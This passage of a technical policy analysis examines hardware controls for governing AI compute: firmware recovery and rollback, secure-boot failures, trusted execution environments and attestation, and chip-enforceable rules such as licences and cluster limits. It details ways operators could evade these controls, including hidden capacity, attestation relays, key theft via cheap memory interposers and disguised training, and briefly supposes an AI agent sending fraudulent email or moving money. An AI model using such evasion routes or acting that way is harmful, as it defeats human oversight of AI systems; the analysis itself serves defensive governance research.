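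Fuses limit how often the counter can increase. Suppose it shared 100 spare bits with the record of used licences, and each increase or licence used one bit. Monthly increases for five years would use 60 bits and leave 40 for licences, so each licence would have to last about 46 days, compared with 18 if licences had all 100 bits. Increasing the counter only four times a year would leave 80 bits, and licences could last about 23 days. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to increase the counter only for serious flaws, not for ordinary updates.

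### What recovery cannot undo

Regenscheid limits recovery to firmware code and critical data, the stored settings a device needs to start and run securely. Recovery does not undo anything the device has done in the meantime. If an AI agent sent a fraudulent email on Tuesday, restoring Monday's firmware on Wednesday leaves the email in the recipient's inbox. If the agent deleted files or moved money, somebody has to reverse those actions on the systems where they took place, and some will be irreversible.

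Copied weights are a particularly clear case. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Over a network link of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes about 13 minutes:

- 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 8 × 10^12 bits
- 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

An operator who discovered the theft after an hour could restore every chip in the building to a known-good state, but the thief would still have the model. Recovery is valuable because it keeps the compromised firmware from doing further harm on those chips, but it cannot replace a control that blocks the theft before it happens.

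Restoring a device can also erase evidence of how an attack worked, so Regenscheid recommends saving the attacked firmware first where practical. An authoriser would need that evidence to find out how much unlicensed computation had taken place and whether other chips had the same weakness. The backup used for recovery should leave out the record of used licences, so that restoring it does not make spent licences usable again.

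### Whether firmware can roll back a model

A developer can easily return to an earlier model by having the serving software load the older file. Firmware cannot restore an earlier model itself, because the chip has no copy of it. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the weights come from the host each time. At most, firmware could refuse to run a model that was not on an approved list, and the host would then have to supply one that was.

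Even this requires the firmware to identify the weights. Secure boot does not help, because the weights are loaded after start-up as ordinary data. The H100's attestation report, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers the device's identity, firmware and security settings, but not the model.

The technique that identifies firmware could in principle identify weights too. It relies on a measurement, which Gloria Z describes as the hardware's reading of some part of the system's state, such as a hash of the program it has loaded. A trusted component could hash the weights as they arrived and check the hash against an approved list. At 10 gigabytes per second, hashing a one-terabyte model would take 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a model that then runs for days. If version 8 of a model turned out to be dangerous, the authoriser could remove its hash from the list and keep version 7's.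 The list would need its own minimum-version counter to prevent the chip from accepting the old list again.

A hash identifies an exact file, so models with nearly the same capabilities can have different hashes. Operators often convert weights to a less precise number format to save memory, and the converted model gives nearly the same answers but has a different hash. A list of forbidden models would therefore miss a slightly altered copy of one of them. A list of permitted models would block that copy, but also every harmless variant that the authority had not yet approved. Operators also divide large models among several chips, so each chip receives only part of the weights, and each way of dividing the model needs its own set of hashes. With three number formats and four ways of dividing the model, one approved model would need twelve sets.

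A hash taken at loading shows which weights the chip received, but someone could change them in memory afterwards unless another mechanism prevents it. New instructions or tools can also make a model behave very differently without changing its weights, and rolling back the weights would not undo that.

### When the manufacturer signs a mistake

Secure boot can work correctly and still run firmware that fails to enforce the lease. The table lists the main ways this can happen, and one case where the check itself fails.

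| Problem | Repair | Chips that the repair may not reach |
|---|---|---|
| A signed release has a flaw | A new release and a higher minimum version | Those whose operators do not install the new release |
| Somebody steals the signing key | Revocation of the key | Those whose operators keep the revocation from arriving |
| The boot ROM has a flaw | New chips | All existing chips with that ROM |
| A flaw comes to light while the chip is running | A restart with a new release | Those whose operators avoid restarting |

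NVIDIA provided a public example of the first problem in 2021. That February, it introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming GPU with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in order to leave more cards for gamers. NVIDIA's Brian Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

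The following month, NVIDIA removed the limiter by accident. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked the complete limiter code. The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, saying it had inadvertently included code meant for internal development, but other websites were already offering copies.

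Owners could lift the restriction by installing an official driver, without forging a signature or tampering with the card. An unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day, so miners had a strong incentive to keep the driver. Smith notes that it had no expiry date and would probably work indefinitely.

The limiter still had some effect after one of its checks disappeared. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer. An execution gate could also benefit from several separate checks, but only if they do not all come from a single file that one mistaken release can replace.

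Anti-rollback would not have prevented the mistake. Smith explained in a reply to readers that every earlier driver for the card had included the limiter. The faulty driver was therefore the newest one, and a minimum-version counter always accepts the newest version. NVIDIA could in theory have raised the minimum with its next driver, but only on cards whose owners chose to install it.

Petrie foresees the same difficulty with AI chips. A chip can keep running a flawed signed release until its counter moves past that version. Petrie therefore recommends thorough testing before each release. If a flaw gets through, the manufacturer should fix it, tell owners to update and raise the counter, and the chip should provide signed evidence that this has happened.

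An authoriser could press operators to update by refusing licences to chips with an old minimum firmware version. This works well if the flawed release still enforces licences, because the operator must update to keep computing. It does nothing against the worst kind of mistake, a release that lets the chip run without a licence, as NVIDIA's driver let cards mine without the limit. An operator with such a release loses nothing by refusing the update.

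If firmware expired, as Aarne and Petrie propose for flexHEG, a flawed release would stop working after perhaps a month, even on chips whose operators ignored every update. But the chip would need a trustworthy clock, and the flaw must not disable the expiry check. The check is more likely to keep working if it runs at an earlier stage of the boot chain than the licence code. Manufacturers can also sign development versions with a separate key that chips on sale do not accept. An unrestricted test version would then not run on those chips, even if somebody published it by accident.

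### Stolen keys and permanent flaws

The minimum-version counter does not stop someone who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key, because the thief can sign any version number. The usual remedy is to revoke the key and replace it. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 lists key revocation as another function of the external security controller. According to the NIST draft, a device with replaceable keys can recover from a theft, but attackers may be able to tamper with the replacement process. Permanent keys avoid that weakness but cannot be replaced after a theft, so Regenscheid encourages designers who use them to plan for a leak in some other way. Revocation also has to reach the chip, and an operator who wanted to use the stolen key could keep the chip offline.

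A flaw in the boot ROM is worse because no update can correct it. In April 2018, the security researcher Kate Temkin and the group ReSwitched disclosed one in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. It let someone with physical access to a console bypass secure boot and run software Nintendo had not approved. Nintendo could not repair the ROM in the millions of consoles it had already sold, though consoles made later contained a fix.

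A games console is a better precedent for an execution gate than most servers are, because its maker also has to restrain the device's owner. The Tegra flaw required physical access to exploit, which made it less serious for owners worried about remote attackers. That requirement did not protect Nintendo, and it would not protect an authoriser whose adversary runs the data centre. The flaw was also present in every console of the same design. A similar flaw in an AI chip would remove the gate from an entire generation, and refusing licences would not help, because the altered firmware would not check for one.

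Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the boot ROM short enough to examine exhaustively. Nertney and Mandakolathur name formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, as one foundation of a root of trust. Most of the boot process can then move into later code that updates can repair. But whoever holds the signing key can also replace that code, so a shorter ROM makes security depend more on the key. Petrie's wired-in security blocks avoid that dependence, but any mistake in them is permanent.

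A second, independent root of trust helps with some of these failures. On H100 boards with the external controller, altered firmware that exploited a flaw in the FSP's boot ROM would still have to pass the controller's check. The protection is weaker against someone who can rework the circuit board, because the controller is outside the GPU.

### After the chip has started

Secure boot checks firmware when the chip starts, and a data-centre server may then run for months. If researchers find a serious flaw on day 10 and the chip does not restart until day 90, it will run for 80 days on firmware that an earlier restart might have rejected. Raising the minimum version does not shorten this period, because the chip compares version numbers only when it loads firmware.

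The lock that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe prevents anyone from replacing the H100's firmware during those months, but the firmware may still mishandle commands. Gu and colleagues found 1,588 kinds of command in NVIDIA's development kit for the interface between the driver and the GPU System Processor's firmware. A mistake in handling any of them might let the host influence code it cannot replace. The NIST draft accordingly tells designers to treat all input from the host's software as untrusted.

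Moving the licence check to a separate, single-purpose part of the chip would protect it from all those commands, provided that part could stop the arithmetic circuits without relying on the resource manager.

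## Trusted execution environments and attestation

Secure boot keeps a chip from running unsigned firmware, but an authoriser in another country cannot see which signed version the chip is running or what the operator has loaded on top of it. Attestation, one part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), provides evidence of both from the chip, so the authoriser does not have to take the operator's word. Chipmakers already sell server processors and GPUs with TEEs, while most designs for execution gates have no working prototype.

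### How a TEE works

A developer may want to serve a model from a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider copy the weights. On an ordinary server, a program called the hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The provider controls the hypervisor, which can read the memory of every virtual machine.

A TEE uses encryption to prevent the hypervisor from reading protected data. Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects a single program in a region called an enclave. Intel's later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use them without rewriting their software. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, as Asad and Grunseid explain. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read its contents only in encrypted form.

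The developer also needs to know that the virtual machine started with the right software. As the virtual machine starts, the processor records a hash of what it has loaded, called a measurement. Later stages of start-up can add hashes to this record but cannot erase the earlier ones. The processor then signs the record with an attestation key. A secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip certifies this key, and a chain of certificates links it to the manufacturer's root certificate. Gloria Z points out that without that chain, the developer would know only that "some key signed the hash".

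A GPU needs its own protection because it has its own memory and controllers. NVIDIA introduced a confidential computing mode with the H100, but a GPU in this mode has to work with a CPU that also has a TEE. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud services, describes the CPU as the "attestation trust anchor" for the pair.

In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory. Gu and colleagues tested the register restrictions on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million register addresses. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% in ordinary mode to 0.02% in confidential mode, or 1,042 registers. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, and Gu and colleagues want it to explain why they remain readable.

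Sources disagree on whether the GPU also encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid say the data there is encrypted, whereas Gu and colleagues say it has to be unencrypted while the GPU works on it. If Gu and colleagues are right, the data is protected by access controls and by the sealed package that holds both the memory and the chip. The lack of encryption would make no difference to an attacker who has only software, but it could matter if the attacker is a laboratory that can open the package.

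### One attestation, step by step

For the developer's model, attestation of the processor and an H100 would go roughly as follows, though the order varies between products:

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. The processor measures the virtual machine.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key, from which they derive the keys that encrypt traffic between them.
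3. The developer sends a nonce, and the processor returns a signed report of the virtual machine's measurement.
4. A checking program in the virtual machine collects the GPU's chain of five certificates. It substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case the driver supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
5. The GPU signs a report containing a nonce and 64 records, which include hashes of its firmware and settings.
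6. The checking program compares those hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for the firmware and driver.
7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state, and programs can start.
8. The developer sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights.

*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a commercial system of this kind, in which the GPU's report lets the recipient verify that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode. The processor's report covers the software that will use the GPU. The developer needs both reports, since software using a genuine GPU could still copy the weights to the provider. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks both reports together.

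### What the report proves

A valid attestation report proves that a chip with a vendor-certified key started with code and settings matching particular hashes, and that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. This proof depends on the vendor's keys being secret and the hardware measuring correctly.

The attestation report does not prove that the code is safe. If the approved program contains a mistake that lets users skip a licence check, its hash will still match the expected value. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical file, but notes that few companies manage this.

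A matching hash also does not prove that the program will enforce a given rule, because the measurement may not cover everything that controls the program. For example, if a serving program reads its safety filter setting from an unmeasured file, the operator could turn the filter off without changing the hash. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

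The measurement also describes the program as it was at launch, and NVIDIA says that attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the operating system, a new report may carry a fresh signature on the same launch measurement. More frequent reports reveal restarts and firmware changes, but they do not necessarily reveal that someone has altered a program in memory.

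*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an attestation report does not show where the chip is. The smuggled chips in the Malaysian case could have produced equally valid reports in China.

The hardest thing to establish is that nothing else is running. Gloria Z notes that an operator could show an auditor one compliant virtual machine while a second, isolated from the first, ran a different model. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part would reach 10^24 operations, a threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in under four months:

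- 10,000 GPUs × 10^15 operations per second × 1% = 10^17 operations per second
- 10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

That threshold is meant for training. The same 1%, or 100 GPUs, could run inference on a forbidden model for a small group from the first day.

NVIDIA's current rules make this somewhat harder on a single server. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its container software require every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, and any virtual machine that uses several GPUs to have all of them. While such a machine was running, a second virtual machine on that server would have no GPU. But the operator could shut the first one down after the check, or use another server. The authoriser would need a list of every GPU, and would have to check each one often enough that the operator could not exploit the time between checks.

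Gloria Z suggests supplementing the reports with measurements of power and network traffic and with surprise challenges. In one such challenge, the auditor asks for a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU with a different model in memory could not fetch the right weights in time. This might catch an operator who had swapped models, but it works only on GPUs the auditor knows about.

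### From a report to a gate

An attestation report doesn't stop anything by itself. It becomes part of a control when someone withholds something the operator needs until the report is satisfactory. The developer, for instance, can withhold the key that decrypts the model weights.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working demonstration of a system for a custodian who leases a valuable model to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own premises but must not get the weights. Mithril, a software company, built the system with the institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The demonstration used an SGX enclave on an Intel processor and COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays.

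The custodian ships the borrower a server with the enclave software but no model. When the server starts, the enclave sends the custodian an attestation report. The custodian uses it to check that the enclave has loaded the right code and that the hardware is isolating the enclave's memory. The custodian and the enclave then agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model.

The custodian also sets a budget, which in the demonstration was a number of queries. The enclave checks the budget with the custodian's server before each answer. When the budget runs out, the enclave requests more, and the custodian can refuse. The custodian can also use its server as an off-switch, because every later query fails once the server is shut down.

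In effect, the borrower has to renew a lease for every query. The custodian can stop the model immediately, whereas a chip with Petrie's example licence might run for another 8.2 days. The drawback is that a network fault also stops the model immediately.

The demonstration controls the use of a model but leaves the borrower free to run any other program on the chip outside the enclave. The control works because the borrower has no other copy of the weights, so it would have no effect on a model that anyone can download or that the borrower trained. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that current hardware can already protect weights without special governance chips. That may be true of weights that start out secret, but a rule about forbidden models also has to cover downloadable models and those the borrower trained.

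Using confidential computing to control the chip itself would require several changes. At present, the server's administrator decides whether to turn confidential mode on, and the user switches the GPU to "ready" after checking its attestation report. For a governance gate, the chip would have to refuse to compute at full speed outside confidential mode, and only a licence signed by the authoriser could make it ready. The authoriser would issue that licence after checking a fresh report against a list of approved programs. The licence would also have to expire, so that the chip had to report again.

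The gate and the report would have to belong to the same chip. Otherwise, an operator might pass the authoriser's questions to a compliant chip and use the resulting licence on another. In a talk on attestation at an industry conference, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed this kind of relay and substitution among the problems the industry still had to solve.

### Protecting the tenant or restraining the owner

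Cloud customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the operator's software. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes TEEs as offering privacy and integrity even when attackers control all of a system's software. However, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers have given up resistance to physical attack to keep the overhead of confidential computing low. A customer therefore has to judge a machine's physical surroundings separately from its attestation report, and trust the cloud provider to keep those surroundings secure.

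This is usually reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the provider has locked cages and cameras and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the machines. Under a governance rule, however, the provider may be the party suspected of breaking it, and the locked cages then keep inspectors out.

A tenant such as a bank wants the protection to work, so it will not send its data if it receives a bad report. But an AI company running a forbidden model on its own machines is both tenant and operator, and it does not want the report to reveal anything. As Gloria Z notes, the parties to a treaty may also have leverage over the hardware vendors.

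Encryption also hides work from the authoriser. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what a tenant's program is doing. A simple governance meter might need those counters. The firmware could perhaps read them internally and release only a daily total, from which an authoriser could learn how much computing took place without learning much about any one user.

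Gloria Z thinks privacy and oversight are compatible if the authoriser inspects the code instead of the data. An approved serving program could send every prompt through a safety filter and publish a log of total use. An auditor would use attestation to confirm that this program was running, without reading anyone's conversations. If the cloud operator has not tampered with the hardware, this seems a better way to enforce a rule than collecting conversations.

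### Flaws that attackers can reach through software

Processor TEEs have needed repeated repairs even against software attacks. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), AMD's early SEV technology let a malicious hypervisor interfere with a virtual machine's memory, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent this. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The TDXdown and Heckler attacks, both disclosed in 2024, affected Intel's TDX. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on flaws in TDX.

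Many attacks on trusted execution environments are side-channel attacks, which learn secrets from a program's timing, power use or other side effects without breaking the encryption. Vendors usually respond by updating firmware or microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An authoriser must therefore know which versions are currently sound and reject attestation reports from chips running any other version.

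That policy works only if the report gives the true version. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD processors used a weak hash to check microcode signatures, so a processor could accept code that AMD had not written. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title suggests, a machine could then prove that it was up to date and still be insecure. An ordinary patch may not help much, because the authoriser would rely on the compromised key to check that the operator had installed it.

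Gloria Z sees the long list of flaws as evidence that the technology is complex rather than hopeless, and expects years of adversarial testing to improve it. The paper on academic replication likewise concludes that known flaws should not stop people from using TEEs to check research results. Both arguments are weaker when cheating is worth more. A state that wants to hide a data centre could buy or develop a new processor exploit, which an academic who wants to fake a result is unlikely to have.

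### Physical attacks for $1,000 or less

In autumn 2025, three groups of findings showed that some physical attacks cost much less than people had thought. All three used an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Protection affected | Cost of equipment | Vendors' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Outside what the products protect against |
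| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Outside what the product protects against |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory; indirectly, NVIDIA GPUs | Under $1,000 | No mitigation planned |

The encryption in these processors always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext. This saves time and space, and it is adequate if nobody can observe or interfere with the connection to the memory. Physical access to this connection was assumed to be too difficult or expensive to worry about, with earlier estimates putting the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, but that assumption failed.

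The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that the processor never ran. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that AI workloads could run without any TEE protection. They could do this without breaking the GPU's circuits because the processor is the trust anchor for both itself and the GPU.

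AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position, according to SC Media. NVIDIA's white paper, published two months earlier, instead lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and says that interposers on the processor's memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, so a customer who relied on the white paper would have expected more protection than the whole system could provide.

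The Mithril demonstration is particularly exposed to this kind of attack because the SGX server is held by a borrower the custodian does not trust. WireTap obtained an SGX attestation key. With such a key, a borrower could make another program look like the approved enclave, and the custodian would send it the model. The borrower would then have its own copy of the weights, making the budget and the off-switch useless.

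The TEE.fail equipment's cost is trivial for the adversaries that governance proposals consider. The clandestine project that Petrie considers could spend $100,000 per chip, a hundred times the price of the equipment. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to partly address the problem for commercial customers by assuring them that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre, where guards can keep strangers away from the hardware. This helps a tenant who trusts the data centre's owner, but not an authoriser who suspects the owner.

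These attacks did not break an execution gate inside an accelerator. Petrie's security blocks check licences without using the processor's attestation key, so a forged processor report would not unlock them, but it could deceive an authoriser into issuing licences. A GPU's main memory is also harder to reach than a server's memory modules. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A design that kept the gate and its attestation key inside the accelerator would therefore avoid this weakness.

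### Confidential computing on GPUs

Researchers have had less time to test GPU TEEs than CPU TEEs, and much of NVIDIA's design is secret. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travels between the H100 and a confidential virtual machine. On the route for management commands, the commands were encrypted but much of their metadata was not, so a hostile host could track the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. On two other routes, some of the signals that coordinate work were unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not assess the route used by ordinary GPU programs because the software is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

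None of this gave them the tenant's data or a forged report. It still matters for a licence check, because a gate that received its instructions over the first route would have to detect missing or repeated messages. In GPUBreach, another 2026 finding, computer scientists at the University of Toronto corrupted a GPU's records of where data is stored and then took over the rest of the computer. They did not demonstrate a defeat of attestation, but any TEE on a GPU relies on similar records to keep programs apart.

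Meanwhile, the number of GPUs that one TEE can cover has grown quickly:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One GPU, or eight in a special mode | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | A rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

The limit matters because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. A one-terabyte model is too big even for eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so a single Blackwell server can hold the whole model within one TEE.

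NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance, then restored it in Blackwell. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a full rack, which also contains 36 processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system has entered production. In *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, Roach reported in July 2026 seeing one run OpenAI workloads.

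A larger TEE is also harder to attest. Every GPU, processor and network switch in the rack has its own identity and firmware, and a verifier needs to know that all of them belong to the same machine. Nertney and Gilson described inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. A large data centre contains many racks, so an authoriser with a perfect report for one rack would still have to account for the others.

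Performance is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential mode for inference. On a server with eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of about 1–3% when the software was configured well, but 30–40% with some standard configurations. Most of the avoidable loss came from encrypting a separate command to the GPU for each small piece of work, and combining the commands removed it. The loss for training on eight GPUs was 10–13%, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data. NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of normal speed, though throughput in its own tests on a newer chip fell by 1–7.5%. A rule requiring confidential mode for inference would therefore slow most lawful operators only slightly, provided their software was up to date.

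### Whether commercial demand will close the gap

In a June 2026 analysis written during a fellowship with MIRI, Gloria Z argues for building governance on the market for private AI services. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a start-up called Tinfoil have all published designs for such services that use TEEs. Before a customer's phone sends a prompt, it can check an attestation report to confirm that the server is running published code. A treaty auditor would need to make much the same check. If companies make these checks reliable because customers will pay for privacy, governments will not have to force them to build a separate system.

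There does seem to be demand for confidential computing. Tech Edition names eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's version, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting some kind of confidential computing, although an industry group that promotes the technology co-sponsored the survey.

Demand for privacy will probably bring better software, clearer standards and lower overhead, since paying customers notice all three. It is less likely to bring better resistance to physical attacks. Customers have so far accepted products that sacrificed this resistance for speed, and AMD and Intel were able to decline to fix TEE.fail because it fell outside the protection they had promised. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service withstand extreme adversaries. Governments that want such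 protection may have to pay for it or require it.

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem, and ordinary customers rarely demand it. Attestation is only as reliable as the circuits that measure the code and protect the key, and outsiders cannot inspect the design, the factory or the supply chain. Access to the factory could reassure an auditor, but everyone else would have to trust that auditor. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders inspect the design, but not the factory or the supply chain.

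AMD, Intel and NVIDIA certify the keys in their own chips, and anyone who can certify a key can produce valid attestation reports for a chip that does not exist. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for treaty parties to rely only on vendors from one country. One remedy is to require signatures from several independent parties. Another is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny variations in its manufacture, so nobody has to generate a key and install it.

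Gloria Z is more optimistic about repairing individual flaws than about accounting for all the computing in a data centre, for which there is no settled design. Ansari is more pessimistic in *Beyond Training*, rating none of twenty mechanisms for governing inference adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, although fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. Today's TEEs are much better suited to a cloud company that wants to prove its compliance to a regulator, because the company has a reason to protect the hardware and not tamper with it.

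## Which rules a chip can check

Attestation can show which program a chip started with, but most rules governments might want concern what the program then does. A licence might permit a certain number of operations, one particular model, or any work except training. Firmware can enforce such a rule only if it can measure something that reliably distinguishes permitted work from forbidden work.

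### What firmware can measure

*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's study of flexHEG (2025) lists five sources of data about a running accelerator. Its memory holds the weights and intermediate results. Its instructions show which kernels it runs (small programs for one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices). Network traffic shows which other chips it exchanges data with. Performance counters record running totals, and power use provides a rough check on them. According to Ansari's hardware survey, the H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and the data that crosses its links to other GPUs and the host. Firmware could also hash code or weights as the chip loads them.

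None of this reveals why someone is using a model. If a nurse and a poisoner ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a certain drug would kill an adult, the chip does the same arithmetic on the same numbers. They differ in what they do with the answer after it leaves the chip. Firmware would struggle even with openly malicious prompts. It could in principle read the tokens from memory, but it would need another language model to interpret them, and it would have to read everyone's conversations.

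*Resourced Authority* builds this limit into its licensing scheme. The hardware attests to facts, such as which model ran, how much compute it used and whether it called only permitted tools. An audit or a court-like process determines whether the model did any harm, and the people affected can challenge the finding. The compute budget must also be in a unit that the hardware can meter.

### Six kinds of rule

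| Rule | Signal | Likeliest error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only with permission | A valid licence | Stopping a lawful operator whose renewal is late | Firmware can check this |
| Stay under a quantity or rate | Cycles, operations or bytes moved | Missing work that the operator has spread over other chips | Firmware can check one chip; a total for many chips needs secure messages between them |
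| Run only an approved program or model | Hashes of code and weights | Refusing a harmless variant | Feasible if the check covers everything the chip loads |
| Connect only to approved chips | Cryptographic identities, traffic on the links | Missing a compromised chip that joins two groups | Plausible against large training runs, weak against inference |
| Run inference but do not train | Patterns in arithmetic, memory use and traffic | Accepting disguised training | Good enough to prompt an inspection, too unreliable to stop a chip automatically |
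| Do nothing harmful | None | Treating the nurse and the poisoner alike | A matter for software and human judgement |

Licences and meters for a single chip need little more than what the lease designs already provide. The rules in the middle of the table are harder to check because they depend on what the chip is running or what it is connected to.

### Telling inference from training

A government might want to let a company serve its existing models but not build stronger ones. Training leaves traces. After each forward pass through the model, the chip runs a backward pass to calculate how to change the weights, then updates them. O'Gara and colleagues add that the largest training runs keep many accelerators steadily near full speed and exchange data between them in characteristic patterns.

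Researchers have built classifiers that recognise such patterns from power use, network traffic and activity on the chip. Ansari reports that the classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But that result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators trying to hide their training.

Even 95% accuracy would be too low for an automatic gate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 training jobs but also flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so about five out of six jobs the gate stopped would be lawful.

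O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could also disguise training by adding irrelevant calculations or dividing the work among several data centres. Petrie and Aarne expect that an open adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it, although the adjustments would waste some computing. As a better defence against a covert adversary, they suggest keeping the logs and scanning them again whenever the classifier improves, because a company that fears exposure would then have to worry that a later classifier could detect a job that passes today.

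Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. A chip that only generates answers is doing inference, even if another chip uses them to update the weights. To recognise the training, a control would have to track the answers from one chip to the other.

When a classifier raises an alarm, an inspector needs a way to check whether it is correct. In one method that Petrie and Aarne describe, the chip stores hashes of its memory at random moments. The operator later supplies the full contents of memory for those moments, along with the code and data that produced each state from the one before. The hashes prevent the operator from inventing a different history. However, the inspector may see trade secrets, and each audit could take skilled engineers a long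 time.

### Limits on clusters

Limiting how many chips can work together doesn't require classifying their work. RAND's "fixed set" does this by slowing any traffic that leaves an approved group of chips, called a pod. Ansari describes a proposal, prompted by a US Commerce Department request for comment, that would cap this traffic below 1 gigabyte per second. An H100's links to neighbouring GPUs carry 900 gigabytes per second.

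Limiting communication between pods to 1 gigabyte per second would severely restrict training. If a training run had to exchange one terabyte at every step, each exchange would take nearly 17 minutes, compared with about 1.1 seconds at 900 gigabytes per second. The limit would barely affect inference. A 300-token answer takes up roughly 1,200 bytes, so the slow link could carry more than 800,000 answers a second. Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so an operator with 10,000 chips in pods of eight could run 1,250 copies of any model that fits on eight chips.

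A cluster limit could therefore allow ordinary inference while making the largest training runs impractical, without having to determine what each chip is doing. It would block inference only for models too large to run on one pod.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it communicates with, and limits how many it exchanges data with. A regulator can raise or lower that limit. This might make it easier to replace broken chips, which is awkward in a fixed set because the replacement has to join a closed group.

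An attacker could get around both versions without defeating the limit on every chip. In some training methods, separate pods of chips work on different data and then average their results, and a few compromised chips could carry those averages between pods. Training methods that need less communication also weaken the limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and rates cluster limits built into chips as speculative.

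### One approved model and three others

Suppose a chip's licence permits only Model A, a chatbot whose weights are in one approved file. An operator tries to load three other files:

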